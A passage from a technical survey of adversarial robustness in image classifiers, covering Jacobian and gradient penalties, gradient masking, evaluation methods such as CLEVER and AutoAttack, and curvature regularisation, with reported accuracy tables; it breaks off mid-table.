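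The attacks were FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the class. PGD took steps of 1/255 and could change each MNIST pixel by up to 32/255. The Jacobian penalty made the network more robust to these attacks and to random noise than the alternatives did. It also outperformed adversarial training, and combining the two made the network more robust still.

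The adversarial training in that comparison was a weak baseline. It used FGSM with step sizes drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.01, or at most about 2.5/255, while the PGD attack in the test could move each pixel more than twelve times as far. The comparison therefore shows only that the Jacobian penalty beats training on very small one-step perturbations, a much easier baseline to beat than training on PGD at the test budget.

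Hoffman and colleagues also tried defensive distillation, which trains a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities at a high softmax temperature. The distilled network seemed robust to FGSM and PGD when they attacked it at temperature 1, but they could easily fool it at the training temperature of 100. They left distillation out of the comparison.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a small convolutional network and ResNet-18, with the same settings for λ and adversarial training as on MNIST. With the penalty, dropout and weight decay combined, the small network reached 78.6% accuracy and a Jacobian norm of 5.2. The penalty again improved robustness to noise and to the Carlini–Wagner attack. Combining it with adversarial training gave mixed results under strong PGD attacks. The paper suggests that PGD may overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and that the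 penalty changes the loss surface on which PGD searches.

Across their networks, a suitable λ could typically double the distance to the nearest adversarial example found, with little loss of clean accuracy.

They trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet once without the penalty and once at each of three penalty strengths from 0.0001 to 0.001. In these results, which they call preliminary, the penalty improved robustness to PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack but made no visible difference under random noise, perhaps because the network already tolerated noise well.

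On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the Carlini–Wagner attack failed to make ResNet-18 misclassify some images at any plotted distance. The attack's settings had not been carefully tuned. A large enough perturbation can turn any image into one of another class, so failure even at large distances points to a problem with the attack.

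## 2017–2020: tests with stronger attacks

An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget, or because the search missed one. Biggio and colleagues had encountered the second problem in 2013, when flat regions of a network's output stalled their gradient descent. By 2018 it was clear that missed examples explained much of the robustness reported for new defences. Methods that make gradients small attracted particular suspicion, because most attacks follow the gradient.

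### Gradient masking

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) coined the term "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* for defences that leave a classifier without useful gradients. Their example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest stored example. Its output is constant almost everywhere, so an attacker has no gradient to follow, but adversarial examples made for a smoothed version of the classifier often also fool the original.

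Their own attack uses the target's output labels but not its gradients. The attacker sends inputs to the target and trains a substitute model to reproduce the labels it returns. The attacker then uses the substitute's Jacobian to choose new inputs, each a small step from an old one, and repeats the cycle. After the last round, the attacker runs FGSM on the substitute and tries the resulting images on the target. With 800 queries and logistic regression as the substitute, this attack fooled MNIST classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google on 96% and 89% of images at ε = 0.3.

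Comparing an attack built on a substitute network with a direct one can reveal gradient masking. Papernot and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15 and attacked it with ε = 0.3. FGSM on the network itself succeeded on 10.1% of images, while examples from the substitute succeeded on 38.5%. Someone who knows a network's weights can do anything an outsider can, so the direct attack should not have been weaker. Training had made the network's own gradients misleading without removing the adversarial examples. When they trained with ε = 0.3 instead, both attacks succeeded on about 1% of images at ε = 0.3, and the direct attack was stronger at ε = 0.4, as expected.

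In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that were claimed to resist attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on masking built into their design, which Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients. Attacks that stayed within the limits set by the original papers broke six of these seven completely and one partly.

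Their attacks repair the gradient according to what has damaged it:

- If a defence contains a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, the attacker runs the real step forwards and substitutes a smooth approximation on the backward pass. This is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA.
- If a defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- If a defence runs a long optimisation loop on the input, gradients through the loop can vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the input in terms of other variables so that the loop leaves it unchanged.

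One of the nine, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Adversarial examples made for a different network lowered this to 67%, and BPDA lowered it to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding had a robust accuracy of 47%.

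None of the nine defences penalised input derivatives. A network trained with such a penalty is an ordinary differentiable function, so an attacker has no rounding or randomness to work around. However, the network may still learn to mask its gradients during training, as in Papernot's example.

### Signs and checks

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
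- Attacks that do not use the network's gradients succeed more often than attacks that do.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack succeed more often.

The earlier toy function, with gap s(x) = 1 − 20 · max(0, x − 0.1), produces several of these. PGD started at x = 0 never moves, whatever the budget. With ε = 0.2, a random point between −0.2 and 0.2 has a one in eight chance of lying beyond the boundary at 0.15. Starting PGD from random points solves the problem here, because a quarter of them lie on the slope. Random starts are less reliable in high dimensions, where a random displacement moves very little along any particular direction.

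*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) turned such lessons into a checklist. It recommends an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence, and at least one attack without gradients. It also recommends transferring adversarial examples from a substitute as similar to the defended network as possible, and never using FGSM as the only attack. Another item is to check that doubling the number of iterations does not produce more successes, since otherwise the attack has not converged. The paper also recommends counting an input as robust only if every attack fails on it. If two attacks each fool the network on half the images, but different halves, the robust accuracy is zero, although each attack alone gives 50%.

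The checklist comes with a warning that its five signs are neither necessary nor sufficient. Many researchers nevertheless came to treat them as a conclusive test, according to Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Popovic and colleagues object that the signs do not cover every case of masking, so a defence can show none of them and still appear robust only because of bad gradients.

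### Saturation of the loss

A confident network has a small loss gradient, because for two classes that gradient is the gradient of the margin s times the probability of the wrong class, up to sign. Here is what happens at a margin of 2 when we multiply all the logits by ten:

| | Original logits | Logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 | 20 |
| Probability of the wrong class | 0.119 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
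| Loss | 0.127 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Loss gradient, as a multiple of the original ∇s | 0.119 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| First-order ℓ2 distance to the boundary | 2 / ‖∇s‖₂ | 2 / ‖∇s‖₂ |

The loss gradient shrinks by a factor of almost six million, while the decision boundary stays exactly where it was.

In exact arithmetic, a very small gradient would not weaken an ℓ∞ attack, which uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. But computers usually work in single precision, with about seven significant digits. When the correct class's logit exceeds the other by 20, its probability rounds to exactly 1, so that logit drops out of the computed gradient and the attack only raises the other logit. Beyond a margin of about 100, the probability of the wrong class also rounds to zero, so the computed gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction.

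In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a CIFAR-10 network from Atzmon and colleagues, whose training method controls the position of the decision boundary. Almost every entry of the loss gradient was zero, and PGD barely reduced the accuracy. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made PGD far more effective.

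Saturation matters for training too, because scaling up the logits lowers both the loss and an input-gradient penalty on correctly classified inputs. Scaling raises both only on misclassified inputs. At a margin of −2, for example, the same scaling raises the loss from 2.1 to 20 and the multiple of ∇s from 0.88 to 10. But a network that fits all its training data has no misclassified inputs to offset the benefit of scaling. This weakness affects double backpropagation and its descendants, including DataGrad and the penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez, as well as penalties on the Jacobian of the probabilities, such as the one Sokolić and colleagues used.

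Penalties on the logits' Jacobian and the cross-Lipschitz penalty are less exposed to saturation, because they rise as the logits grow and so discourage it. Neither rules out a flat stretch like the one in the toy function, so an attack that relies on gradients can still fail.

### The CLEVER score

One response to unreliable attacks was to measure robustness without attacking. Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee divides the logit gap by the largest gradient norm in a ball around the input, but computing that maximum is infeasible for large networks. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed estimating it from samples. Their score, CLEVER, works as follows for an input x, a rival class and a radius R:

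1. Draw a batch of random points from the ball of radius R around x.
2. At each point, compute the dual norm of the gradient of the logit gap, and keep the largest value in the batch.
3. Repeat this for many batches.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima. This distribution has an upper end point, which serves as the estimate of the true maximum.
5. Divide the gap at x by the estimate. The score is the result, or R if R is smaller.

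The score is feasible to compute for ImageNet networks. In a later experiment, its inventors used 200 batches of 1,024 points, which required about 205,000 gradients for each input and rival class.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER's estimate of a bound may not be a valid bound. His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network, rounding each pixel value up to one of 255 levels. The predictions hardly change, but the gradient is zero at almost every point, so the function looks constant at the sampled points and CLEVER gives it a high score.

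CLEVER applies only to Lipschitz continuous functions, and a staircase is not one, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep, arbitrarily narrow ramp. For a 224-by-224 colour image and 205,000 samples, the ramps must take up less than about one part in 30 billion of each step before the samples are likely to miss them all. Single precision cannot represent anything so narrow, so on a real computer the ramp becomes a jump again. However, Goodfellow also argues that rounding makes every non-constant function on a computer jump in this way. Saturated sigmoid units can also make the score fail by accident, and the user gets no warning.

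Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they compute gradients of the logits, which avoids saturation in the softmax, and sample at random points, which often lie outside a small flat region around the input. They intend the score for designers who know how their network works and can use BPDA to handle a staircase function. They tested this on an ImageNet network with two transformations that mask gradients. For the class the network ranked second, the average CLEVER score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with coarser pixel values and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so the transformations did not inflate the score. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average perturbation of 0.206 on the plain network. The scores were below this, as estimates of a lower bound should be.

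The reply addresses masking that the user already knows about, and Goodfellow had accepted that such a user might get reasonable estimates. It does not address failures that go unnoticed, or saturated units inside the network, which remain when the logits are used. Sampling can also fail without any staircase. For example, the toy function can be spread over 784 dimensions by making the gap 1 − 20 · max(0, u · δ − 0.1), where δ is the displacement from x and u is a fixed unit vector. The boundary is then 0.15 away. A random point in a ball of radius 0.2 typically moves only 0.007 along u, so the slope, which starts at 0.1, is 14 standard deviations away. All 205,000 gradients would be zero and the score would be 0.2, which is above the true distance. BPDA would not help, because the function is already continuous, with a Lipschitz constant of only 20.

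### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack tests a network with four attacks whose settings are fixed, so researchers no longer have to tune them. It counts an input as robust only if all four attacks fail.

Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole allowed range. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point so far. One version maximises cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

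DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the DLR is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by ten gives −20/40, the same value, so saturation does not affect this loss. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets each of nine wrong classes in turn.

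The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. Like DeepFool, it uses a linear approximation of the boundary between two logits, so saturation of the softmax does not affect it either. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to misclassification. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients, so it can succeed where all gradients are useless.

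The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. With the cross-entropy loss, robust accuracy averaged over 43 networks was 54.8% under the best version of ordinary PGD and 54.0% under Auto-PGD. Switching Auto-PGD to the DLR loss lowered the average to 48.5%.

Four CIFAR-10 networks show why one attack is not enough. All figures are robust accuracies in per cent, at ε = 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031:

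| Defence | Originally reported | Cross-entropy | DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Control of the decision boundary | 43.2 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| Only the largest activations kept | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| A replacement for softmax cross-entropy | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |

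The second row is Atzmon's network. Its original evaluation was nearly right, although an attack on cross-entropy alone would have given almost twice the true figure. The third network is discontinuous, which makes FAB fail completely and weakens both versions of Auto-PGD. Only the gradient-free attack came close to the combined result. With more queries and restarts, it reduced accuracy to 8% on a sample of 500 images.

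AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of 49 networks without random components, and the exception was only 0.03 points higher. Accuracy dropped by more than 10 points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for eight. Networks trained with curvature penalties lost only about three points. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test because its attacks do not adapt to the defence. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best known estimate. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the leaderboard covered more than 120 networks by 2022.

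### Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks

One of the defences that AutoAttack broke, from *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2019), shapes input derivatives directly. When displayed as pictures, the loss gradients of adversarially trained networks loosely resemble the input image, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Chan and colleagues therefore asked whether training a network to have image-like gradients would make it robust.

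Their method, JARN, borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that a second one cannot tell from real ones. (What they call the Jacobian is the gradient of the loss, ∇ₓL.) Each training step goes as follows:

1. Add uniform noise of up to ε to every pixel and compute the cross-entropy loss.
2. Compute ∇ₓL, which has the same shape as the image.
3. Pass it through a small adaptor, a single convolutional layer that maps its values to the range of pixel values.
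4. Let a discriminator network estimate whether the result is a real training image.
5. Update the classifier to lower its cross-entropy and to fool the discriminator. Update the adaptor to fool the discriminator too.
6. At intervals, update the discriminator to tell the two apart.

Using JARN for only the last quarter of training worked about as well as using it throughout. A pass through CIFAR-10 took 217 seconds, compared with 704 for adversarial training with seven PGD steps.

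The theoretical support came from earlier work by Etmann and colleagues. Let g be the gradient of the gap between the top two logits. If the gap is linear near x, it equals g · x + b for some constant b. The first-order distance to the boundary is then at most

|g · x| / ‖g‖₂ + |b| / ‖g‖₂

The first term measures how well the gradient lines up with the image. But this is an upper limit on the distance, so a well-aligned gradient allows a large distance but doesn't guarantee one. The adaptor can also rescale the gradient, so JARN mainly constrains the gradient's pattern and does little to limit its norm directly.

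Chan and colleagues reported these CIFAR-10 accuracies, in per cent, at ε = 8/255:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0 | 13.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform noise only | 94.0 | 67.4 | 44.6 | 19.7 | 7.5 |
| Double backpropagation | 95.7 | 28.3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| FGSM adversarial training | 91.7 | 94.5 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
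| JARN | 93.9 | 67.2 | 50.0 | 27.6 | 15.5 |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3 | 56.2 | 55.5 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| JARN with FGSM adversarial training | 84.8 | 65.7 | 60.1 | 51.8 | 46.7 |

FGSM adversarial training is a clear example of learned gradient masking. The trained network is more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, but five PGD steps reduce its accuracy to 0.25%.

JARN's reported accuracy of 15.5% under a 20-step attack was modest, and about half of it could have come from the noise that JARN adds to its training images. More worryingly, accuracy was 27.6% at 10 steps, so the attack had not converged by then. Croce and Hein retrained JARN with the published code and ran ordinary PGD on cross-entropy with 100 steps and five restarts, which reduced accuracy to 1.89%. AutoAttack reduced it to 0.26%.

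Chan and colleagues had checked for masking by testing JARN on adversarial examples made for an adversarially trained network. JARN kept 76.7% accuracy, far more than under the direct attack, and they concluded that it did not rely on masking. The later tests support this in part. Auto-PGD reduced accuracy drastically, while FAB left 58% and Square Attack 71%, which is the opposite of what useless gradients would produce. JARN's gradients led to adversarial examples, but following them took more than 20 steps. Plotting accuracy against the number of steps reveals this problem, but a transfer test cannot. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes treating masking as a matter of degree, which suits this case.

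Croce and Hein's tables do not cover JARN combined with FGSM adversarial training, or JARN on MNIST. The MNIST result looks doubtful, because JARN kept 98.1% accuracy at ε = 0.3 under 40 steps of PGD without adversarial training. The best MNIST network under AutoAttack at that budget kept 94.0%, and it used a training method designed to produce robustness certificates.

### Tests of the earlier penalties

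JARN's failure is weak evidence about penalties that reduce the norm of the Jacobian, because JARN does not aim to reduce it. The double backpropagation row in the table is more relevant, although the input-gradient penalty was only a baseline for another method there. The penalty raised accuracy under FGSM from 13.4% to 28.3% but gave no protection against ten PGD steps. However, that network was more accurate on clean images than the standard one, which suggests that the penalty was weak, since stronger penalties usually reduce clean accuracy somewhat.

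Finlay and Oberman surveyed the experimental evidence on gradient penalties as a defence, including the work of Ross and Doshi-Velez, Hein and Andriushchenko, and Jakubovitz and Giryes, and called it mixed. They noted that input-gradient penalties had not yet matched adversarial training with several attack steps. They then tested their own version, which penalises the squared ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Besides PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, they used the Boundary attack, which needs only predicted labels, and LogBarrier, which does not rely on local gradients. For each image they kept the smallest successful perturbation from any of the four attacks.

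| Training | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4.4% | 70.8% | 98.9% |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.5% | 24.9% | 70.4% |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 9.0% | 18.5% | 58.7% |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 53.9% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 16.3% | 22.9% | 46.0% |

The stronger penalty left a robust accuracy of 41.3% at 8/255, where the double backpropagation network of Chan and colleagues had none. Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as better by about five points. That is true of the version trained at 2/255, but the version trained at 8/255 is almost 13 points better at 8/255, though it loses much more clean accuracy. These are the developers' own figures. PGD found the closest adversarial example for most images, but one of the other attacks did so for a significant share, so testing with PGD alone would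 have overestimated the robustness.

There is less evidence from strong attacks about penalties on the logits' Jacobian. Neither Athalye and colleagues nor Croce and Hein tested the cross-Lipschitz penalty or the networks of Jakubovitz and Giryes or of Hoffman and colleagues, so their results do not show that these methods are broken. A successful attack on a method would not necessarily rule out the idea behind it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, a 2020 study of thirteen defences, notes that some techniques from the defences it attacked may still improve robustness in another form.

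The original tests of the Jacobian penalties have different weaknesses. Jakubovitz and Giryes relied mainly on DeepFool, which is unaffected by rescaling the logits but can fail when the network is flat around the input. Hoffman and colleagues used PGD, and saturation of the loss might have made their method look less effective than it was. Their undefended MNIST network had a Jacobian norm about thirty times that of the penalised one. Larger logits would make its loss more likely to saturate, so it may have looked more robust than it was. Their Carlini–Wagner attack failed on some ResNet-18 images, which is one of the five signs of masking, although the attack's untuned settings could also explain the failures.

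## 2018–2020: gradient penalties, adversarial training and curvature

Adversarial training with several PGD steps lost only a few points under the stronger tests, while penalties on the loss gradient did much worse. To first order, however, training on one-step adversarial examples is the same as penalising that gradient. The difference must come from the extra attack steps and the curvature of the loss, which the first-order argument leaves out.

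### Equal results at a small budget

Lyu and colleagues had derived the first-order equivalence between gradient penalties and adversarial training, but had not compared the two methods under attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made that comparison with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They trained separate versions using an ℓ1 or ℓ2 penalty on the loss gradient, one-step adversarial examples, seven-step PGD or the cross-Lipschitz penalty, each at many strengths. They then attacked every network with PGD, changing each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3/255.

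At a given clean accuracy, networks trained with gradient penalties, one-step adversarial training or PGD training were about equally vulnerable. The cross-Lipschitz penalty did worse at high strengths. The average norm of the loss gradient predicted a network's vulnerability almost exactly, whichever training method was used. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradient were also nearly proportional across networks, so penalising either one protected against both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. This proportionality would fail if the gradients were concentrated on a few pixels, but training did not produce such gradients.

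Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concluded that adversarial vulnerability is largely a first-order effect. This is well supported for perturbations of size 1.3/255, but the usual size on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about six times larger. For a smooth loss, the effect of the slope grows in proportion to the perturbation size and the effect of curvature grows with its square, so curvature matters about six times more relative to the slope at 8/255. Finlay and Oberman's gradient penalty did perform worse than adversarial training at that size.

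The experiments also showed that, during training, the gradient norm fell on the training images but rose on the test images. This is a problem for any method that controls gradients only at the training inputs.

### The square root of the input dimension

Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that the effect of an FGSM perturbation grows in proportion to the number of inputs if the average magnitude of the weights stays the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that this magnitude shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Standard initialisation gives the weights into a unit with d inputs a variance proportional to 1/d, which keeps the size of the signal steady from layer to layer. A typical weight then has size about 1/√d, so an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can change the output of a linear unit by about ε · d · (1/√d) = ε√d.

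They proved that the same rule holds for deep ReLU networks. The derivative of a logit with respect to one input is a sum over all the paths that connect them. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if a ReLU along it is off. With hidden layers of widths n₁ to n_L, there are n₁n₂…n_L such paths. The weights into each layer have variance 2 divided by the number of inputs, and half the ReLUs are off, so the average square of one path's contribution is 2/(d · n₁n₂…n_L). The paths are uncorrelated, so these averages add up and the widths cancel:

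average of (∂zₖ/∂xₘ)² = n₁n₂…n_L · 2/(d · n₁n₂…n_L) = 2/d

Each entry of the Jacobian is of order 1/√d, where d is the input dimension, regardless of the network's depth and width. The ℓ2 norm of a logit's gradient does not depend on d, but its ℓ1 norm, which matters for ℓ∞ attacks, grows as √d. The ℓ1 norm is therefore seven times larger for images of 224 by 224 pixels than for images of 32 by 32.

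The theorem assumes that:

- the weights are random with mean zero, and independent between layers;
- each ReLU is off half the time, independently of the weights;
- every input pixel has the same pattern of paths to the output.

Convolutional networks satisfy the last condition except at the image borders. The theorem does not cover residual networks, and average pooling makes the gradients smaller than the theorem predicts.

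More importantly, the theorem describes networks before training, when they classify at random and their robustness does not matter. To test whether the scaling persists after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 by 256 pixels by copying pixels, and trained a network for each size. After ordinary training, the ℓ1 norm still grew with √d, although the larger images contained no new information. Strong PGD training removed this dependence, and the trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was then the same at every size.

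They also trained networks on real photographs from 12 merged ImageNet classes. With PGD training, the full 256-by-256 images gave a better trade-off than smaller versions did. These results suggest that the theorem describes ordinary training, in which gradients start large and little pushes them to shrink, rather than a general law that more pixels make a classifier more vulnerable.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on the Jacobian

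Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, explained the advantage of multi-step attacks through the power method, a standard way to compute a spectral norm. It starts from a random input direction v and repeats two operations:

1. Compute u = Jv and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute v = Jᵀu and scale it to length 1.

Each round of power iteration multiplies the component of v along each right singular vector of J by the square of the corresponding singular value. The component with the largest singular value soon dominates, so v approaches the leading right singular vector, the input direction that J stretches most.

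A PGD step has a similar form. A forward pass gives the logits at the current point, the attack's loss turns them into a direction u in logit space, and a backward pass gives Jᵀu, which determines the next move. The theorem of Roth and colleagues states when the two procedures coincide exactly:

- The whole ball of allowed perturbations lies within one linear piece of a ReLU network, so J is constant there.
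- The attack's step size tends to infinity, so every step forgets the previous position and lands on the edge of the ball.
- The attack maximises ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖q, the distance between the perturbed and the original logits, under an ℓp budget, with p and q each equal to 1, 2 or ∞.

Adding this attack's loss, with weight λ, to the ordinary loss is then the same as training on

L(x) + λε · max over ‖v‖ₚ = 1 of ‖J(x)v‖q

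The maximum is called the (p, q) operator norm, and for p = q = 2 it is the spectral norm.

A single backward pass from the direction p − y gives the loss gradient, Jᵀ(p − y), where p is the vector of predicted probabilities. Roth and colleagues argue that this gradient is generally a poor approximation to the leading singular vector of J, so a gradient penalty or one-step adversarial training may not stop an iterative attack.

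An example with exactly linear logits shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct class, A, leads class B by 3 and class C by 7. Moving a distance a in one direction reduces the lead over B by a, and moving a distance b at right angles to it reduces the lead over C by 10b. The attacker may move a total distance of 1. The nearest boundary is the one with C, 0.7 away. But C has a probability of only 0.0009, so it contributes little to the loss gradient, which points mostly towards B. With very large steps, PGD on cross-entropy proceeds like this:

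| Step | a | b | Lead over B | Lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 2.02 | 5.20 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 2.08 | 3.17 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 2.71 | −2.58 |

The one-step attack fails and the three-step attack succeeds. A penalty on the loss gradient at the starting input would mostly make the lead over B less sensitive to input changes, even though B was never the threat. A penalty on the norm of J would instead mostly reduce the sensitivity of the lead over C.

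This explanation applies only when there are at least three classes. With two, p − y always points the same way, so within one linear piece the extra steps give no new direction. The leading singular vector is not always the direction that most easily changes the prediction. If J has rows (10, 1) and (10, −1), its leading right singular vector is (1, 0), which raises both logits equally and changes no prediction. Moving along (0, 1) can close the gap between the logits, although J stretches that direction ten times less.

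The theorem's conditions do not hold in practice, where the ball contains many linear pieces and the attack usually maximises cross-entropy. Roth and colleagues therefore measured how closely real attacks align with the singular vectors of the Jacobian, taken at the last hidden layer of a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. For every training method, adversarial perturbations aligned strongly with the leading singular vectors and less with lower-ranked ones. The alignment weakened as the perturbations grew, as one would expect when J changes with distance from the input. It was stronger in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones.

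They also trained networks with a penalty on the spectral norm of J at each training input, using ten rounds of the power method. These networks were as robust to PGD as networks trained with ℓ2 adversarial training, at similar clean accuracy (84.6% against 83.6%). Penalising the spectral norm of each weight matrix instead barely changed the singular values of J or the robustness.

However, this does not clearly show that controlling J at the data points is enough. Roth and colleagues found it more stable to penalise ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖₂², and the settings they list for the trained networks include an ε equal to the attack's budget. This version evaluates the network at the edge of the ball, as adversarial training does, so it also penalises changes in J between x and x + εv. It takes as much computation as adversarial training. The attacks were all PGD, with ten steps by default, and the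 paper reports no gradient-free attacks.

The power method can also converge to the wrong value for some norms. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* gives the example of a 2-by-2 diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. For p = 2 and q = ∞, the version that Roth and colleagues use returns 1 instead of 2 with probability 0.295, because it selects whichever output is larger after the first multiplication and never switches. The corresponding attack gets stuck in the same way under the theorem's conditions.

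### The curvature of the loss

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, looked at the second-order term of the loss:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the loss gradient and H its Hessian, both with respect to the input. Let c be the rise in loss that would change the answer, and ν the largest eigenvalue of H, assumed positive. A perturbation of length r can raise the loss by at most ‖g‖₂r + ½νr². Setting this equal to c and solving for r gives a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, as long as the quadratic approximation holds:

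r ≥ (‖g‖₂ / ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc / ‖g‖₂²) − 1 )

The bound is exact if g points along the direction of greatest curvature. With c = 1 and ‖g‖₂ = 1, the bound is 1 when there is no curvature, 0.5 for ν = 4 and 0.2 for ν = 40. If a penalty reduces the gradient to zero, the bound becomes √(2c/ν), which is 0.22 for ν = 40, so shrinking the gradient of a strongly curved loss raises the bound very little.

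Adversarial training reduces the curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took an ordinary 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and trained it further on DeepFool examples for 20 passes through the data. The large eigenvalues of H shrank dramatically. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy changed as follows:

| Network | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.0% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 56.9% |

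A 20-step attack does far more damage to the original network than a one-step attack, because the network's gradient changes quickly from point to point. On the fine-tuned network, the extra steps gain the attack only four percentage points.

Adversarial training produces a loss that is close to linear and has a gentle slope. This is consistent with Goodfellow and colleagues' view that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, since a linear loss is dangerous only if it is steep.

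### Curvature regularisation

To test whether low curvature causes the robustness or merely accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised curvature directly. Their method, CURE, minimises

L(x) + λ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖₂²

where z is the sign of the loss gradient scaled to length 1, and h is a small distance. The difference between the two gradients is approximately h · Hz. Measuring it over a finite distance is essential for ReLU networks, because their logits are piecewise linear. They chose the gradient's own direction because it is usually one of high curvature. Its normalised inner product with the top eigenvector of H averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for random vectors.

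The CURE penalty takes two backward passes per step, and 20 epochs are enough to fine-tune an existing network. PGD training needs around ten backward passes per step and starts from scratch. On a wide residual network, CURE reached 41.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. More PGD steps lowered CURE's accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack left it at 44.5%, so there was little sign of gradient masking.

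CURE thus recovered most of the benefit of adversarial training without training on the loss at adversarial examples. This is strong evidence that reducing curvature is a large part of what adversarial training does. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap could come from higher-order terms or from the choice of λ and h.

### Local linearity regularisation

Curvature at a single point says little about the far side of the ball. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, instead measured the largest error of the linear approximation anywhere within the budget:

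γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇L(x)|

By the triangle inequality, any allowed δ can change the loss by at most |δ · ∇L(x)| + γ(ε, x). Unlike the quadratic bound, this bound involves no approximation, but for a deep network one can only search for the maximum that defines γ(ε, x), with no guarantee of finding it.

They used γ to examine why the number of steps in adversarial training matters so much. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and tested them with a strong attack that targets every wrong class in turn:

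| PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Typical γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4% | 0.0% | about 10 |
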